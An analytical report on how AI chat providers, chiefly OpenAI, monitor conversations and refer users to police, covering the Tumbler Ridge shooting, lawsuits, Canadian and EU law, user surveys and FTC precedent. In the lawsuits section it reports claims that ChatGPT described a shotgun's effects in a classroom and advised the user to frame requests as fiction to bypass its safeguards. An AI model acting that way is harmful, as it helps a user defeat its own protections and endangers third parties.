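OpenAI's policy on government requests for user data, effective 1 January 2026, covers legal demands and emergency requests (OpenAI, 2026). US police need a warrant or its equivalent to read the administrator's sessions, but a subpoena or court order is enough for information that doesn't include content. OpenAI's Irish company serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and it requires a judge's authorisation under Irish law. Police outside Ireland must usually go through their own government to get that authorisation. Police can also ask OpenAI to preserve a user's data for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they seek the required legal document.

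In an emergency, an officer can ask OpenAI for data without a warrant. The officer must describe the emergency, explain why there is no time for legal process and say how the data would help. OpenAI may then hand over the data if it believes in good faith that this is necessary to prevent death or serious physical injury.

The policy has no separate rule for referrals. Its emergency clause is broad enough to cover a disclosure that nobody requested, but the procedure that follows is written for officers who ask. OpenAI promises to tell users before it answers a government demand, unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional. A referral does not answer a demand, so this promise does not require OpenAI to tell the administrator about one.

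| | Legal demand | Emergency request | Referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | Police or another agency | Police or another agency | OpenAI |
| Test for disclosing content | A warrant or its equivalent in the US | Danger of death or serious physical injury | "Imminent and credible risk of harm to others" |
| Does a judge check it first? | Yes, for a US warrant | No | No |
| Does OpenAI promise to tell the user? | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, but it may withhold notice if this could cause danger | No |

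Other providers reserve similar powers in more general language. Google's undated policy on government requests, which covers its services as a whole, allows disclosure to prevent death or serious physical harm and gives school shootings and suicide prevention as examples. Anthropic's 2025 consumer privacy policy allowed it to disclose personal data when it judged this necessary to protect anyone's health and safety. This is wider than OpenAI's test because it requires neither an emergency nor a serious injury. These clauses show users that a report is possible but don't specify what would lead to one.

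### The disclosure of August 2025

OpenAI described its police referrals in *Helping people when they need it most*, a blog post of 26 August 2025 about users in mental distress. Referral came third in a list of safeguards, after training ChatGPT to respond with empathy and to direct people to crisis hotlines. The passage's heading, "Escalate risk of physical harm to others for human review", doesn't mention the police.

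OpenAI said that when it detects users planning to harm others, it sends their conversations to a small team of reviewers who can ban accounts. If the reviewers find that a case involves "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", the company "may refer it to law enforcement". It did not refer self-harm cases, out of respect for the "uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions".

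The passage was clear and caused public anger, but a user who wondered whether ChatGPT could report her had little reason to look in a post about emotional support. The passage also left practical questions unanswered. heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with – and has a connection to authorities* asked OpenAI whether it scanned every chat, including those of paying subscribers, and had received no answer by publication. The article also raised the question of whether OpenAI would contact police where the user lives or where the company is based. Police in San Francisco can do little about a threat in Germany, but OpenAI would need to know where the user is to contact the right German force.

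OpenAI soon made an exception for minors to its policy of not reporting self-harm to the police. According to *ChatGPT will now contact police if it detects “imminent harm” from user*, a reposted news article, OpenAI said it would try to reach a distressed teenager's parents and, if it couldn't, would contact the authorities in cases of imminent harm. For adults, OpenAI later added Trusted Contact, a feature that lets users choose someone to be alerted if they may need support.

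### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, two months before that post, OpenAI's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and had described violent scenarios to ChatGPT. Decoder.ca's *OpenAI Debated Police Warning in Tumbler Ridge* (2026) reports that about a dozen employees discussed the case and some urged the company to notify the authorities. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police.

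On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

OpenAI met with a representative of the provincial government the next day about opening an office in Canada. The Post Millennial, a partisan outlet relaying a Globe and Mail report, quotes a statement from the premier's office that OpenAI did not tell any member of government it might have evidence. OpenAI asked for a contact at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, on 12 February. The public learned of the ban from news reports on 20 February, and OpenAI then confirmed it.

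On 26 February, after a meeting with Canadian ministers, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy explained the decision in a letter (O'Leary, 2026). She wrote that reviewers in June had not identified "credible and imminent planning", but that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would report the same account to the police under the new criteria. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

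O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun to refine the new criteria with outside experts "several months ago". Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect but got no answer. If they were in force before 10 February, OpenAI had a rule that would have led it to report Van Rootselaar, and it had her old account on file. The letter doesn't mention any attempt to apply the new criteria to accounts that OpenAI had already banned. Doing so for every ban would be a lot of work, but there must be far fewer bans for violence that staff had seriously considered reporting.

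Van Rootselaar also had a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police released her name. SOFX reports that she created it after the ban, but OpenAI's later court filing makes this less certain. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), the company told the court that use of "the account" averaged about 30 messages a day from January to October 2025 and about three a day from November. OpenAI closed the first account in June, so either these figures combine the two accounts, or they cover only the second and she was already using it when OpenAI banned the first. In the latter case, a search in June for her other accounts might have found it.

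Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in a letter in April, writing, "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

### How the threshold changed

OpenAI published its current wording on 28 April 2026.

| | August 2025 post | April 2026 post |
|---|---|---|
| Danger required | "An imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" | "An imminent and credible risk of harm to others" |
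| What OpenAI does | "May refer it to law enforcement" | "We notify law enforcement" |
| Target, means and timing of the violence | Not mentioned | The user may not have stated them |
| Who helps to decide | A small team trained on the usage policies | Trained reviewers, with mental health and behavioural experts for difficult cases |

The most important change to the test's wording is the last, which The Next Web (2026) describes as a lower threshold under which a user no longer has to discuss "the target, means, and timing" of an attack. OpenAI had not told users in its August post that these details counted, so the public learned of the old practice only when the company relaxed it.

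OpenAI also replaced "may refer" with "notify", which sounds like a commitment, and "serious physical harm" with "harm". The second change may not mean much, since the whole April post is about violence. OpenAI still requires the risk to be imminent, which is hard to reconcile with the new flexibility. A reviewer who doesn't know when an attack will happen has to infer that it will be soon from something else, such as the user's mood or a recent purchase. OpenAI says it uses "structured criteria" for such cases but hasn't published them. Careful readers could therefore still disagree about whether the April post covers the June 2025 account, and only O'Leary's letter confirms that it does.

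### The lawsuits

Families of the victims filed the first seven lawsuits in California. Teachers and students who were at the school filed another 30 at the start of September 2026. According to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026), the premier blamed the new lawsuits on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation. The province sued on 21 September, and by November the court had 41 claims.

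The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI was negligent because it recognised a danger and told nobody who could act on it. They say two employees who reviewed the account found a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. ChatGPT's replies are also at issue. CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) summarises an investigation by the magazine Mother Jones. The magazine reported that the chatbot had described the effects of a shotgun in a classroom and advised Van Rootselaar to present her requests as fiction to get around its safeguards.

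OpenAI asked the court on 18 November to dismiss the claims. It argues that the First Amendment protects chatbot conversations, that product liability law does not cover ChatGPT because it is a service, and that the company had no duty to warn. One plaintiff, a victim's husband, had relied on the duty to protect others that California imposes on psychotherapists. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed therapist.

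The comparison with therapists has some basis, because many people confide in ChatGPT as they would in a therapist. But California law limits a therapist's duty to cases involving a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim, and OpenAI says that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. If that is right, the plaintiffs are asking for a broader duty than therapists have. The internal debate gives them a stronger argument, because OpenAI can't easily claim that nobody could have foreseen a danger that its own staff discussed.

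On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the chat logs sealed. According to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026), she allowed only narrow redactions, including of tactical advice on making weapons. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs' complaints were due to be made public, largely unredacted, on 8 December. The judge had not yet decided whether OpenAI had a duty to report. She had set a hearing for 17 December on OpenAI's request to move the case to British Columbia.

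### Canada's bills

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026, four months after the shooting. The bill would require a chatbot to interrupt a conversation immediately if the user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The same would apply to suicide and self-harm.

DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) explains that the bill relies on transparency rather than requiring companies to notify the police. Companies would have to publish safety plans, and The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* notes that each plan must set out the company's criteria for escalating cases to the RCMP, if it has any. OpenAI would have to reveal much more about its threshold than it does now, while a competitor that never reported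 anyone could just say so.

The bill's effect on monitoring is disputed. The Canadian law firm Osler, in *Bill C-34 at a glance*, interprets it as imposing no duty to search proactively for harmful content. In the Epoch Times article, an officer of a civil-liberties group campaigning against the bill argues that a company can't interrupt every dangerous conversation without checking all of them. He is right in practice, although the largest providers already check their chats. He also expects companies facing penalties of up to 3% of global revenue to send doubtful cases to the police as a precaution. This is less convincing, because the penalties would apply to failures such as not interrupting a chat, and the bill contains no penalty for failing to report one.

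The provincial government wanted more than the bill offers, and its attorney general, Niki Sharma, has asked for changes to the Criminal Code. In late November, a House of Commons committee was still studying C-34, and both chambers still had to pass it before it could become law. DLA Piper expects the regulations that fill in the bill's details to take years.

A separate bill would require electronic service providers to keep more metadata and lower the threshold for police to obtain it, in some cases without a warrant, according to The Korea Times' *Canada pushing controversial bill on personal data access* (2026). The House of Commons has approved the bill, and the Senate proposed amendments on 25 November. Neither bill would have required OpenAI to report the June 2025 account.

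### When the law permits a report and when it requires one

In the US, the main federal law on voluntary disclosure is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It generally bars companies that carry or store the public's electronic communications from revealing the contents of those communications. An exception, 18 U.S.C. § 2702(b)(8), allows but does not require a company to disclose them to a government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. OpenAI's emergency policy follows this wording closely.

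It is uncertain whether the Act covers chatbots. The Act applies to services that let users send and receive communications, and to services that store or process data for the public. ChatGPT stores and processes what users type, but the Act protects content held by storage and processing services only if the provider has no authority to access it for purposes other than storage and processing. OpenAI's right to train on consumer chats weakens the case that the Act protects them. A business customer whose contract rules out training would have a stronger claim to protection.

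Judge Corley found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She was ruling on whether to seal documents, so another court could decide differently after fuller argument. If her view prevails, OpenAI would no longer need an emergency under the Act to report users, and its own published threshold would be one of the few limits left. If the Act does apply, a provider that reported vague or distant threats could violate it, unless users had agreed to such reports in the terms.

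Child sexual abuse material is treated differently. US providers that learn of apparent material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. The law doesn't require providers to look for it. OpenAI publishes its figures, which show about 75,000 reports in the first half of 2025. Canada also has a reporting law for internet services, and *Bill C-216* (House of Commons of Canada, 2025) would clarify which services that law covers. A duty to report works reasonably well here because possessing the images is a crime and software can match many of them against known files. By contrast, a violent conversation is usually legal, and its meaning depends on what the user intends to do next.

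The EU goes furthest in requiring reports. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act applies when a hosting service becomes aware of information that makes it suspect that a crime involving a threat to someone's life or safety has happened or is likely to happen. The service must promptly inform the authorities of the country concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. If it can't tell which country that is, it must inform the authorities where it is established or has its legal representative, or Europol, the EU's police agency.

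Article 18 sets a lower threshold than OpenAI's, since it requires a suspicion rather than a credible risk, and the danger doesn't have to be imminent. If Van Rootselaar had lived in France, and if ChatGPT counts as a hosting service, OpenAI would have struggled to explain why a case that some of its staff wanted to report did not amount to a suspicion. OpenAI's policy for government requests has a section on its Irish company but doesn't mention Article 18. European users who rely on OpenAI's published threshold may therefore underestimate how readily the company must report them.

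### Should the threshold be lower?

The best argument for reporting more cases is that the provider has only some of the relevant information. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* reports that the police had dealt with Van Rootselaar several times before the shooting and had apprehended her under the Mental Health Act more than once. OpenAI's reviewers presumably didn't know this. Violent fantasies that seem ambiguous to a reviewer could look much more serious to an officer who knows the person's history.

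Requiring a stated target, means and timing was also a poor test, because it mainly identified people careless enough to state them. A person can plan an attack without telling a chatbot which building or which day, as this case may show.

But a lower threshold also means many more mistaken reports. In a hypothetical example, 900 of ChatGPT's 900 million users are planning an attack, and the provider reports 90% of them and 0.01% of everyone else. The police then receive 810 correct reports and about 90,000 mistaken ones. They would have to sort through all of them to find the real warnings, which could be delayed. Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, supports Bill C-34 but objects for the same reason to a rule that companies report every disturbing conversation. He also cautions against assuming that a report would certainly have prevented the attack, and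 the earlier police contacts lend his view some support.

A mistaken report can do more damage than a mistaken ban. Armed officers may arrive at the home of a novelist, or of someone in a mental health crisis who is frightened of them, and such visits sometimes end in injury or death. The police may keep a record even if they find nothing. People who have violent thoughts they don't want to act on may also stop talking about them. OpenAI's privacy reason for not reporting self-harm applies to their conversations too, but a threat to others endangers people who have no say. Some people intend to harm both themselves and others, as Van Rootselaar's suicide shows, and a reviewer who sees mainly the suicidal messages could mistake a danger to others for a private crisis.

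There is very little evidence to settle this. OpenAI promised "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement" in its February letter, but it appears to have published no count of these referrals, and its April post contains none. To judge the threshold, outsiders would also need to know how many reports led the police to a real danger and how many led them to somebody harmless, and providers depend on the police for that information.

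Based on what is known, it was right to drop the requirement for a target, means and timing, as long as a trained person reads the conversation before anyone calls the police. Lowering the threshold to "suspicion", as in Article 18, is harder to defend without figures. A provider can also act without reporting the user to the police. It can interrupt the chat, offer to connect the user with a human crisis worker or, if the user has agreed beforehand, alert a friend.

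### Do agent sessions get different treatment?

OpenAI's published rules don't distinguish between chats and agent sessions. Its August and April posts refer to "conversations", and its government policy covers user data in general, so a warrant could cover the files and screenshots in an agent session as well as the prompts.

An agent session can show steps towards violence, such as an order for materials or a search for a building's floor plan, whereas a chat shows what someone says about it. Those steps could make it easier to tell a plan from a fantasy, but they could also mislead, since the agent may have taken some of them unprompted.

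Agents can also commit crimes that put nobody in physical danger. Anthropic worked with the authorities as it banned the accounts behind a 2025 espionage campaign that misused Claude Code, although the harm was to organisations' data. OpenAI's threshold of harm to others is written for violence, so users can't learn from it when OpenAI would report a suspected hacking session to the police. This gap is more relevant to the administrator, whose server tests resemble an attack.

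Whether a provider reports a user to the police may depend more on its arrangement with the business customer than on the type of session. With zero data retention, the provider may have no transcript to hand over. Under Anthropic's customer-held monitoring, Anthropic has only an alert without the text, and the customer's security team largely decides whether to report.

The threat in an agent session may also come from someone other than the user. For example, the administrator's agent might sort her mail and read a message in which a former colleague threatens to kill his wife. OpenAI's August wording, about "users who are planning to harm others", doesn't cover the colleague, who isn't the user. Article 18 applies to any information that raises a suspicion, whoever wrote it, so in the EU a reviewer who opened that session could have to report a man who has never used the service.

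## What do users know about monitoring, and how have they reacted to learning of it?

Many users suspect that their chats aren't private, but they know little about what providers do with them. Most of the evidence comes from three US studies. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's *Survey* tested people's knowledge of specific practices. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) measured whether ChatGPT users expected privacy. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) drew on interviews with people who use general chatbots for mental health support.

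| Study | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuckDuckGo | 1,944 US adults | Did they know six facts, including "Human employees can review your chats"? | 43% knew none of the six |
| Tran and colleagues | 300 US adults who use ChatGPT | Do they agree that "My chats with bots like ChatGPT will stay private"? | Average of 40 out of 100, where 50 is neutral |
| Kwesi and colleagues | 21 US adults, interviewed in August and September 2024 | Open questions, such as where the provider stores chats and for how long | 17 had only vague notions of how companies store or use their data |

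### Staff access, deletion and opt-outs

DuckDuckGo's survey asked about staff review, but its published summary doesn't report how many people knew about it. Since 43% of respondents knew none of the six facts in the survey, at most 57% knew about staff review, and the true share may be much lower. Only 25% knew that the authorities can subpoena chats. A third of self-described active AI users also knew none of the facts, so regular use doesn't seem to teach people much. DuckDuckGo promotes its own rival chat service on the same page, so it benefits if readers find the results alarming.

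An average of 40 in the ChatGPT survey indicates mild doubt, though individual answers varied widely. The score doesn't show what people were worried about, because someone who expects hackers to steal her chats would give the same low score as someone who knows about safety review. Despite this doubt, 47% of the sample had discussed health with ChatGPT and 35% had discussed their personal finances.

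Seven of the 21 people interviewed mistakenly believed that US health-privacy rules such as HIPAA protected what they told a chatbot about their mental health. One assumed that she had agreed to the kind of confidentiality a therapist offers when she clicked to accept the terms. Another guessed, more accurately, that researchers had access to her chats and used them "somewhere else".

There is less evidence on deletion and training opt-outs. *Beyond PII* (2025) cites a study by Malki and colleagues in which many participants had mistaken expectations about the effects of both. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), about half of the interviewees wanted to know who could access their conversations, and one wanted independent proof that companies delete chats as promised. Neither DuckDuckGo nor Tran and colleagues asked whether people know that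 safety review continues after a training opt-out. This is probably the easiest point to get wrong, because a user who has opted out has good reason to think she has protected her privacy.

Tran and colleagues also ran an experiment on disclosure. Each participant rated 30 short scenarios in which an organisation received their ChatGPT conversations. The scenarios varied in who received the data, for what purpose, and whether the user had been told. Participants rated the sharing about four points less appropriate on the 100-point scale when the user had not been told than when the user had been asked for consent beforehand. When users were told but not asked, the ratings were about the same as when they were asked. The purpose made no significant difference, even when it was fighting terrorism.

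This supports disclosure only modestly. The average rating across all the scenarios was 38, so people disliked most of the sharing whether or not they knew about it. The scenarios also involved giving chats to another organisation, such as a hospital or a government agency, so people might judge a provider's own safety reviewers differently.

### What agent users understand

Research on agents has focused on what they collect and what users will let them do, rather than on who at the provider may read the session. For *PrivWeb*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 Chinese users of agents that operate a screen, including OpenAI's Operator and Claude's computer-use tool. Many had no clear idea what the agents collected or shared. Some guessed, without evidence, that companies stored their data on cloud servers or used it to improve products. One asked whether a captured image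 would be "reused, either multiple times or for other purposes".

The participants' guesses were good, given that OpenAI could keep Operator's screenshots for 90 days after deletion. But the participants were well-educated, 14 of the 15 were men, and some had built agents themselves. Since even they had to guess, ordinary users probably know less.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) studied software practitioners, who presumably understand agents better than most people. Some interviewees were still unsure how tools like Claude Code use data. One said that when several sub-agents work at once, "you can't really perceive" what they are doing. In the accompanying survey, 61.7% of respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 58.9% said the same of e-mail or other personal information.

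Users may abandon such refusals once they find an agent useful. The refusals are also hard to maintain because an agent's screenshots capture more than the task needs.

### Anger at the police disclosure

OpenAI's disclosure in August 2025 that it might report users to the police drew an immediate reaction online. *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* (Al-Sibai) collected posts from writers, academics, lawyers and programmers. Their most common objection was that armed police often make a mental health crisis worse. The novelist John Darnielle wrote sarcastically that involving the police would "surely help".

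Others worried about where the policy would lead. Charles McGuinness, an AI developer, recalled Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about technology companies' cooperation with US surveillance, and thought it reasonable to suspect that OpenAI was already passing on interesting material. Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, pointed out that criminal defence lawyers often write about crimes, so a tool that might report their queries could threaten client confidentiality.

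Al-Sibai raised the problem of swatting, in which someone makes a false threat in another person's name to send armed police to their home. She also noted that Sam Altman had recently called for conversations with ChatGPT to have the kind of privacy people expect from a therapist, lawyer or doctor. His proposal conflicts with the policy less than she suggests, since therapists may also have to act on serious threats. But a user who had heard only Altman's remark would have expected more confidentiality than OpenAI offered.

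Ari Cohn of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, came closest to defending the policy. He called it an "entirely predictable course correction" after people had blamed OpenAI for harm to unwell users and sued the company, though he was blaming the critics for the policy more than praising it. Nobody quoted in the article argued that referrals would save lives.

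### Criticism for reporting too little

Six months later, after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, politicians criticized OpenAI for not reporting a user. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the company's promised changes "cold comfort" to those affected, according to The Logic, a Canadian business news site. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, reports that he also found it unacceptable for companies to decide on their own whether to report such concerns. Michael Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, writes that the federal AI minister was disappointed by OpenAI's response and that the justice minister threatened regulation if the company didn't change.

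Public opinion in Canada favoured some duty to report. A March survey of 4,005 Canadian adults, included in the Angus Reid Institute's *Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents* (2026), asked whether companies like OpenAI should "be legally required to report this to Canadian authorities" when a user discusses "illegal, or potentially illegal, topics".

| Answer | Share |
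|---|---|
| Yes, even if it's potentially illegal | 32% |
| Yes, if it's illegal | 45% |
| No, not at all | 9% |
| Not sure | 15% |

Among people aged 55 and over, 43% of men and 46% of women chose the broadest duty, compared with 17% of men and 25% of women under 35.

The most popular answer is hard to turn into a rule. Describing violence to a chatbot is usually legal, so a duty to report only illegal activity might not have covered the Tumbler Ridge account. The question also described the suspect as someone other than the respondent and didn't mention that companies would have to scan everybody's chats to find such users. Tran and colleagues asked people about their own conversations, which may be one reason their participants were much less accepting.

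Some Canadians wanted more reporting even though they distrusted the companies that would do it. In a survey of The Logic's subscribers, 77% supported mandatory reports of suspected imminent violence, but under 1% "greatly" trusted chatbot companies to protect their personal information. Subscribers who chose to answer don't represent the country. Their two views are compatible, because a person who distrusts OpenAI may be especially unwilling to let its staff decide whether to report.

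The earlier privacy objections also returned. Geist said it was understandable to look for someone to hold responsible, but argued that making companies liable for reporting private conversations creates its own risks. JCCF (2026), a Canadian civil-liberties group, warned that the proposals could bring private AI conversations under state surveillance. Diab argued in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that providers lack the context to know which threats are real. The two waves of criticism came largely from different people in different countries, so they don't show that users changed their minds.

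### Has behaviour changed?

Chatbot use kept growing after the police disclosure. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024. The question had changed slightly, but probably not enough to explain a 16-point rise. A mass departure is therefore unlikely, but new users could have outnumbered a smaller group who left, and people who stayed could have become more guarded. The survey also came before the reports about Project Lily, OpenAI's use of contractors to review chats.

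Some evidence suggests that users censor themselves, though it is self-reported. Ten of the 21 people interviewed by Kwesi and colleagues withheld or disguised details. One removed anything that could identify her, and another asked the chatbot to treat her problems as those of a 65-year-old woman in a book. *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025), an analysis of Reddit posts, found that users avoided direct disclosures for similar reasons.

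The interviews took place a year before OpenAI's police disclosure, so these precautions were not a response to news about monitoring. Interviewees were more worried that chats would reach employers, insurers or hackers. The other 11 took no precautions. Some trusted the company, some thought resistance was pointless, and some hoped their data would help improve the model for others.

Evidence of users switching between providers is also mostly anecdotal. In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), several participants had chosen Claude over ChatGPT because of Anthropic's stated privacy protections at the time. One used Claude "almost exclusively" for mental health and wellness. Users may not notice when the protections they relied on change, as Anthropic's did in 2025 when it began training on consumer chats by default.

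Tran and colleagues cite organisations in medicine, journalism and fact-checking that have adopted open models, which they can run on their own computers, because of concerns about client data or their own valuable information. Adopting an open model is a bigger change than avoiding certain topics, but these organisations have staff to run the software, and the examples predate the police disclosure. In its summary, DuckDuckGo urges readers to switch to more private services but does not report how many have cancelled a subscription, moved to an encrypted service or started running a model at home. Its own product offers anonymous access to models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which hides the user's identity, but the model still has to process what the user writes.

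Studies of government surveillance offer an analogy. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that traffic to terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell after the Snowden revelations of June 2013, but couldn't establish each reader's motive. A year later, Penney published a survey that asked internet users how they would react to hypothetical situations, including government surveillance. It asked about their motives, but recorded only what they expected to do.

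Chatbot users might react less strongly, because being banned by a company is less frightening than being arrested by a government, or more strongly, because a chat reveals much more than a visit to an encyclopaedia page. Penney could measure the change using Wikipedia's public page-view data. A similar test for ChatGPT would need OpenAI's records of how often people raised sensitive topics before and after August 2025, and collecting those would require analysing users' chats.

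### Why a published policy still surprises people

Thirteen of the 21 interviewees said they never read privacy policies, and one complained that companies make them 18 pages long "on purpose". Even people who read the policies would have missed OpenAI's disclosure about police referrals, which appeared in a blog post.

Even users who read the policies may not recognise the practice. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a review of policies from six AI developers, criticises ambiguous words such as "may". A reader can't tell from "may" whether a company does something every day, rarely or never. A phrase such as "improve model performance" also doesn't suggest that a contractor might read a conversation about someone's marriage. This helps explain how users can distrust chatbots in general and still be shocked by Project Lily, since they expected a company to use their data but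 hadn't pictured a person reading it.

The empty chat window encourages this misunderstanding by suggesting privacy, as Tom's Guide observes in *OpenAI paid contractors to read ChatGPT conversations*. One of the people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed felt safer describing traumatic experiences to ChatGPT because it "isn't an actual person" and wouldn't judge her. Human review removes that reason for confiding in the chatbot. An agent in the user's own browser may seem even more private, since the tabs and mailbox look the same as before the agent could see them.

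A notice at the moment of typing may work better than a policy page. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), a small group of students tried a simulated chatbot with a privacy panel and said it made them more cautious. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested a browser add-on that highlights private information and pauses the agent before it uses the most sensitive items. The 14 people who tried it perceived less privacy risk than they did with versions that gave them no control, and found it no more tiring to use. But the add-on's detection was only about 75% accurate on average, so some of their confidence may have been misplaced.

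## Does undisclosed monitoring break US consumer-protection or wiretap law?

The US has no general federal law that requires companies to tell users they are being monitored, so anyone who objects to hidden monitoring has to rely on older and broader laws. Consumer-protection law works best against a provider that has broken a promise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, acts against deceptive and unfair business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. Wiretap laws, which legislators wrote with telephones in mind, restrict listening in on other people's conversations. They work best against a company that nobody knew was part of the conversation.

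### How the FTC decides what is deceptive or unfair

Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, the FTC asks whether a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. The statement, omission or practice must also be material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's conduct or decisions (FTC, 2016). The agency doesn't have to prove that anyone was harmed (Fair, 2019).

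In *International Harvester* (1984), a case about tractors that could spray hot fuel, the FTC decided that saying nothing about a subject usually isn't deceptive, although a half-truth can be. It found the manufacturer's silence unfair instead. A provider that disclosed its automated classifiers but not its human review would therefore risk a deception charge, while one that never mentioned monitoring would more likely face an unfairness charge.

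The test for unfairness has been part of the FTC Act since 1994. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Unfairness is usually harder to prove, because the provider can cite the practice's benefits.

Three FTC settlements come closest to the monitoring of AI sessions.

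| | Sears Holdings, 2009 | Ring, 2023 | Gateway Learning, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company told customers | Its software would track "online browsing" | Its cameras would make their homes safer; its terms claimed a right to use recordings to improve products | It would not rent out their personal data without consent |
| What the FTC said it did | Recorded bank statements, prescriptions and details of e-mails | Gave all employees and hundreds of contractors access to private videos | Rented out the data, then rewrote its policy and applied it to data it already had |
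| Outcome | Destroy the data; disclose any future tracking prominently | Pay $5.8 million; delete certain videos and the algorithms built from them | Pay $4,608; get express consent before sharing the older data |

None of these cases reached a judgment. The Sears agreement contained no finding of wrongdoing, according to a commentary on Mondaq. Companies study settlements because they show what the FTC is prepared to challenge, but a court could still reject the agency's reasoning. Consumers can't sue under the FTC Act, so the administrator would need a state law or another federal one to seek compensation.

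### Monitoring disclosed only in a long policy

Sears paid customers $10 to join an online community and install what it called research software. According to the FTC's settlement announcement, Sears revealed the full extent of the tracking only in a lengthy licence agreement at the end of a multi-step registration. Research Live's *Sears to destroy web tracking data* puts the disclosure at the 75th line. When the FTC approved the final order, it said the software captured the contents of shopping carts, library borrowing histories, and the sender, recipient and subject of web-based e-mails. The software also tracked some activity unrelated to the internet.

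The FTC considered the disclosure inadequate even though it was accurate and customers had accepted it. According to the National Law Review, the order stands for the principle that a company cannot use a long privacy notice to bury practices consumers would not expect.

This principle creates more legal risk for quality review than for safety scanning. Most people know that e-mail services filter spam, so a reasonable user might expect software to check chatbot conversations for abuse. Fewer would expect a review like Project Lily. The FTC could argue that the name of ChatGPT's training setting, "Improve the model for everyone", is true but leaves out much of what users need to know, as "online browsing" did.

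OpenAI has a stronger defense than Sears had, because its help page describes human review in ordinary language and users don't have to read a contract to find it. Sears also tracked activity on other companies' websites, while OpenAI reviews what people send to its own service. But OpenAI would struggle to argue that human review is immaterial, because its advice to leave out sensitive information shows that it expects knowing about the review to affect what people type.

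An unfairness claim would be weaker. Users who know that the setting matters can avoid most quality review by changing it. Users can't avoid safety review without giving up the service, but safety review has larger benefits, including for users whose accounts an attacker has taken over. The injury would also be hard to show if a reviewer saw one ordinary chat without a name, but easier if the reviewer saw a medical history and could work out whose it was.

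### Monitoring that contradicts a promise

If a provider promised that no person could read a user's sessions and its staff then read them, the FTC would have a straightforward deception case. Under settled law, a specific false promise about a service is deceptive if it matters to customers, and a correct statement deep in another document doesn't necessarily cure the deception.

The FTC's case against Ring, Amazon's home security camera company, shows how the agency treats internal access to private material. The FTC alleged that before Ring tightened its controls, every employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine could open any customer's videos, whether or not their work required it. Over three months in 2017, one employee watched thousands of recordings belonging to at least 81 women, some from cameras in bedrooms and bathrooms.

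The FTC also objected to viewing that Ring had authorised. Ring had people review and label videos to train its algorithms, relying on terms that gave it a general right to use recordings for product improvement and development. The FTC considered that wording inadequate notice of extensive human review. OpenAI's phrase "improve model performance" is very similar, so the Ring case is the closest precedent for Project Lily.

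ChatGPT still differs from a bedroom camera in important ways. OpenAI states outright that people may read chats, and its contractors don't see usernames. ChatGPT users also choose each message they send, whereas a bedroom camera records people who have forgotten about it. This last difference is smaller for an agent, which may take screenshots the user never looks at.

Many of the providers' privacy claims are too vague to support a strong deception case. "You control your data" could mean many things, and courts often treat such slogans as advertising talk. Anthropic's claim that its customer-held monitoring gives "complete privacy" is more specific, and a business could check it against the data Anthropic receives. OpenAI's promise that only a "limited number" of people have access is more specific than the slogan but less specific than Anthropic's claim.

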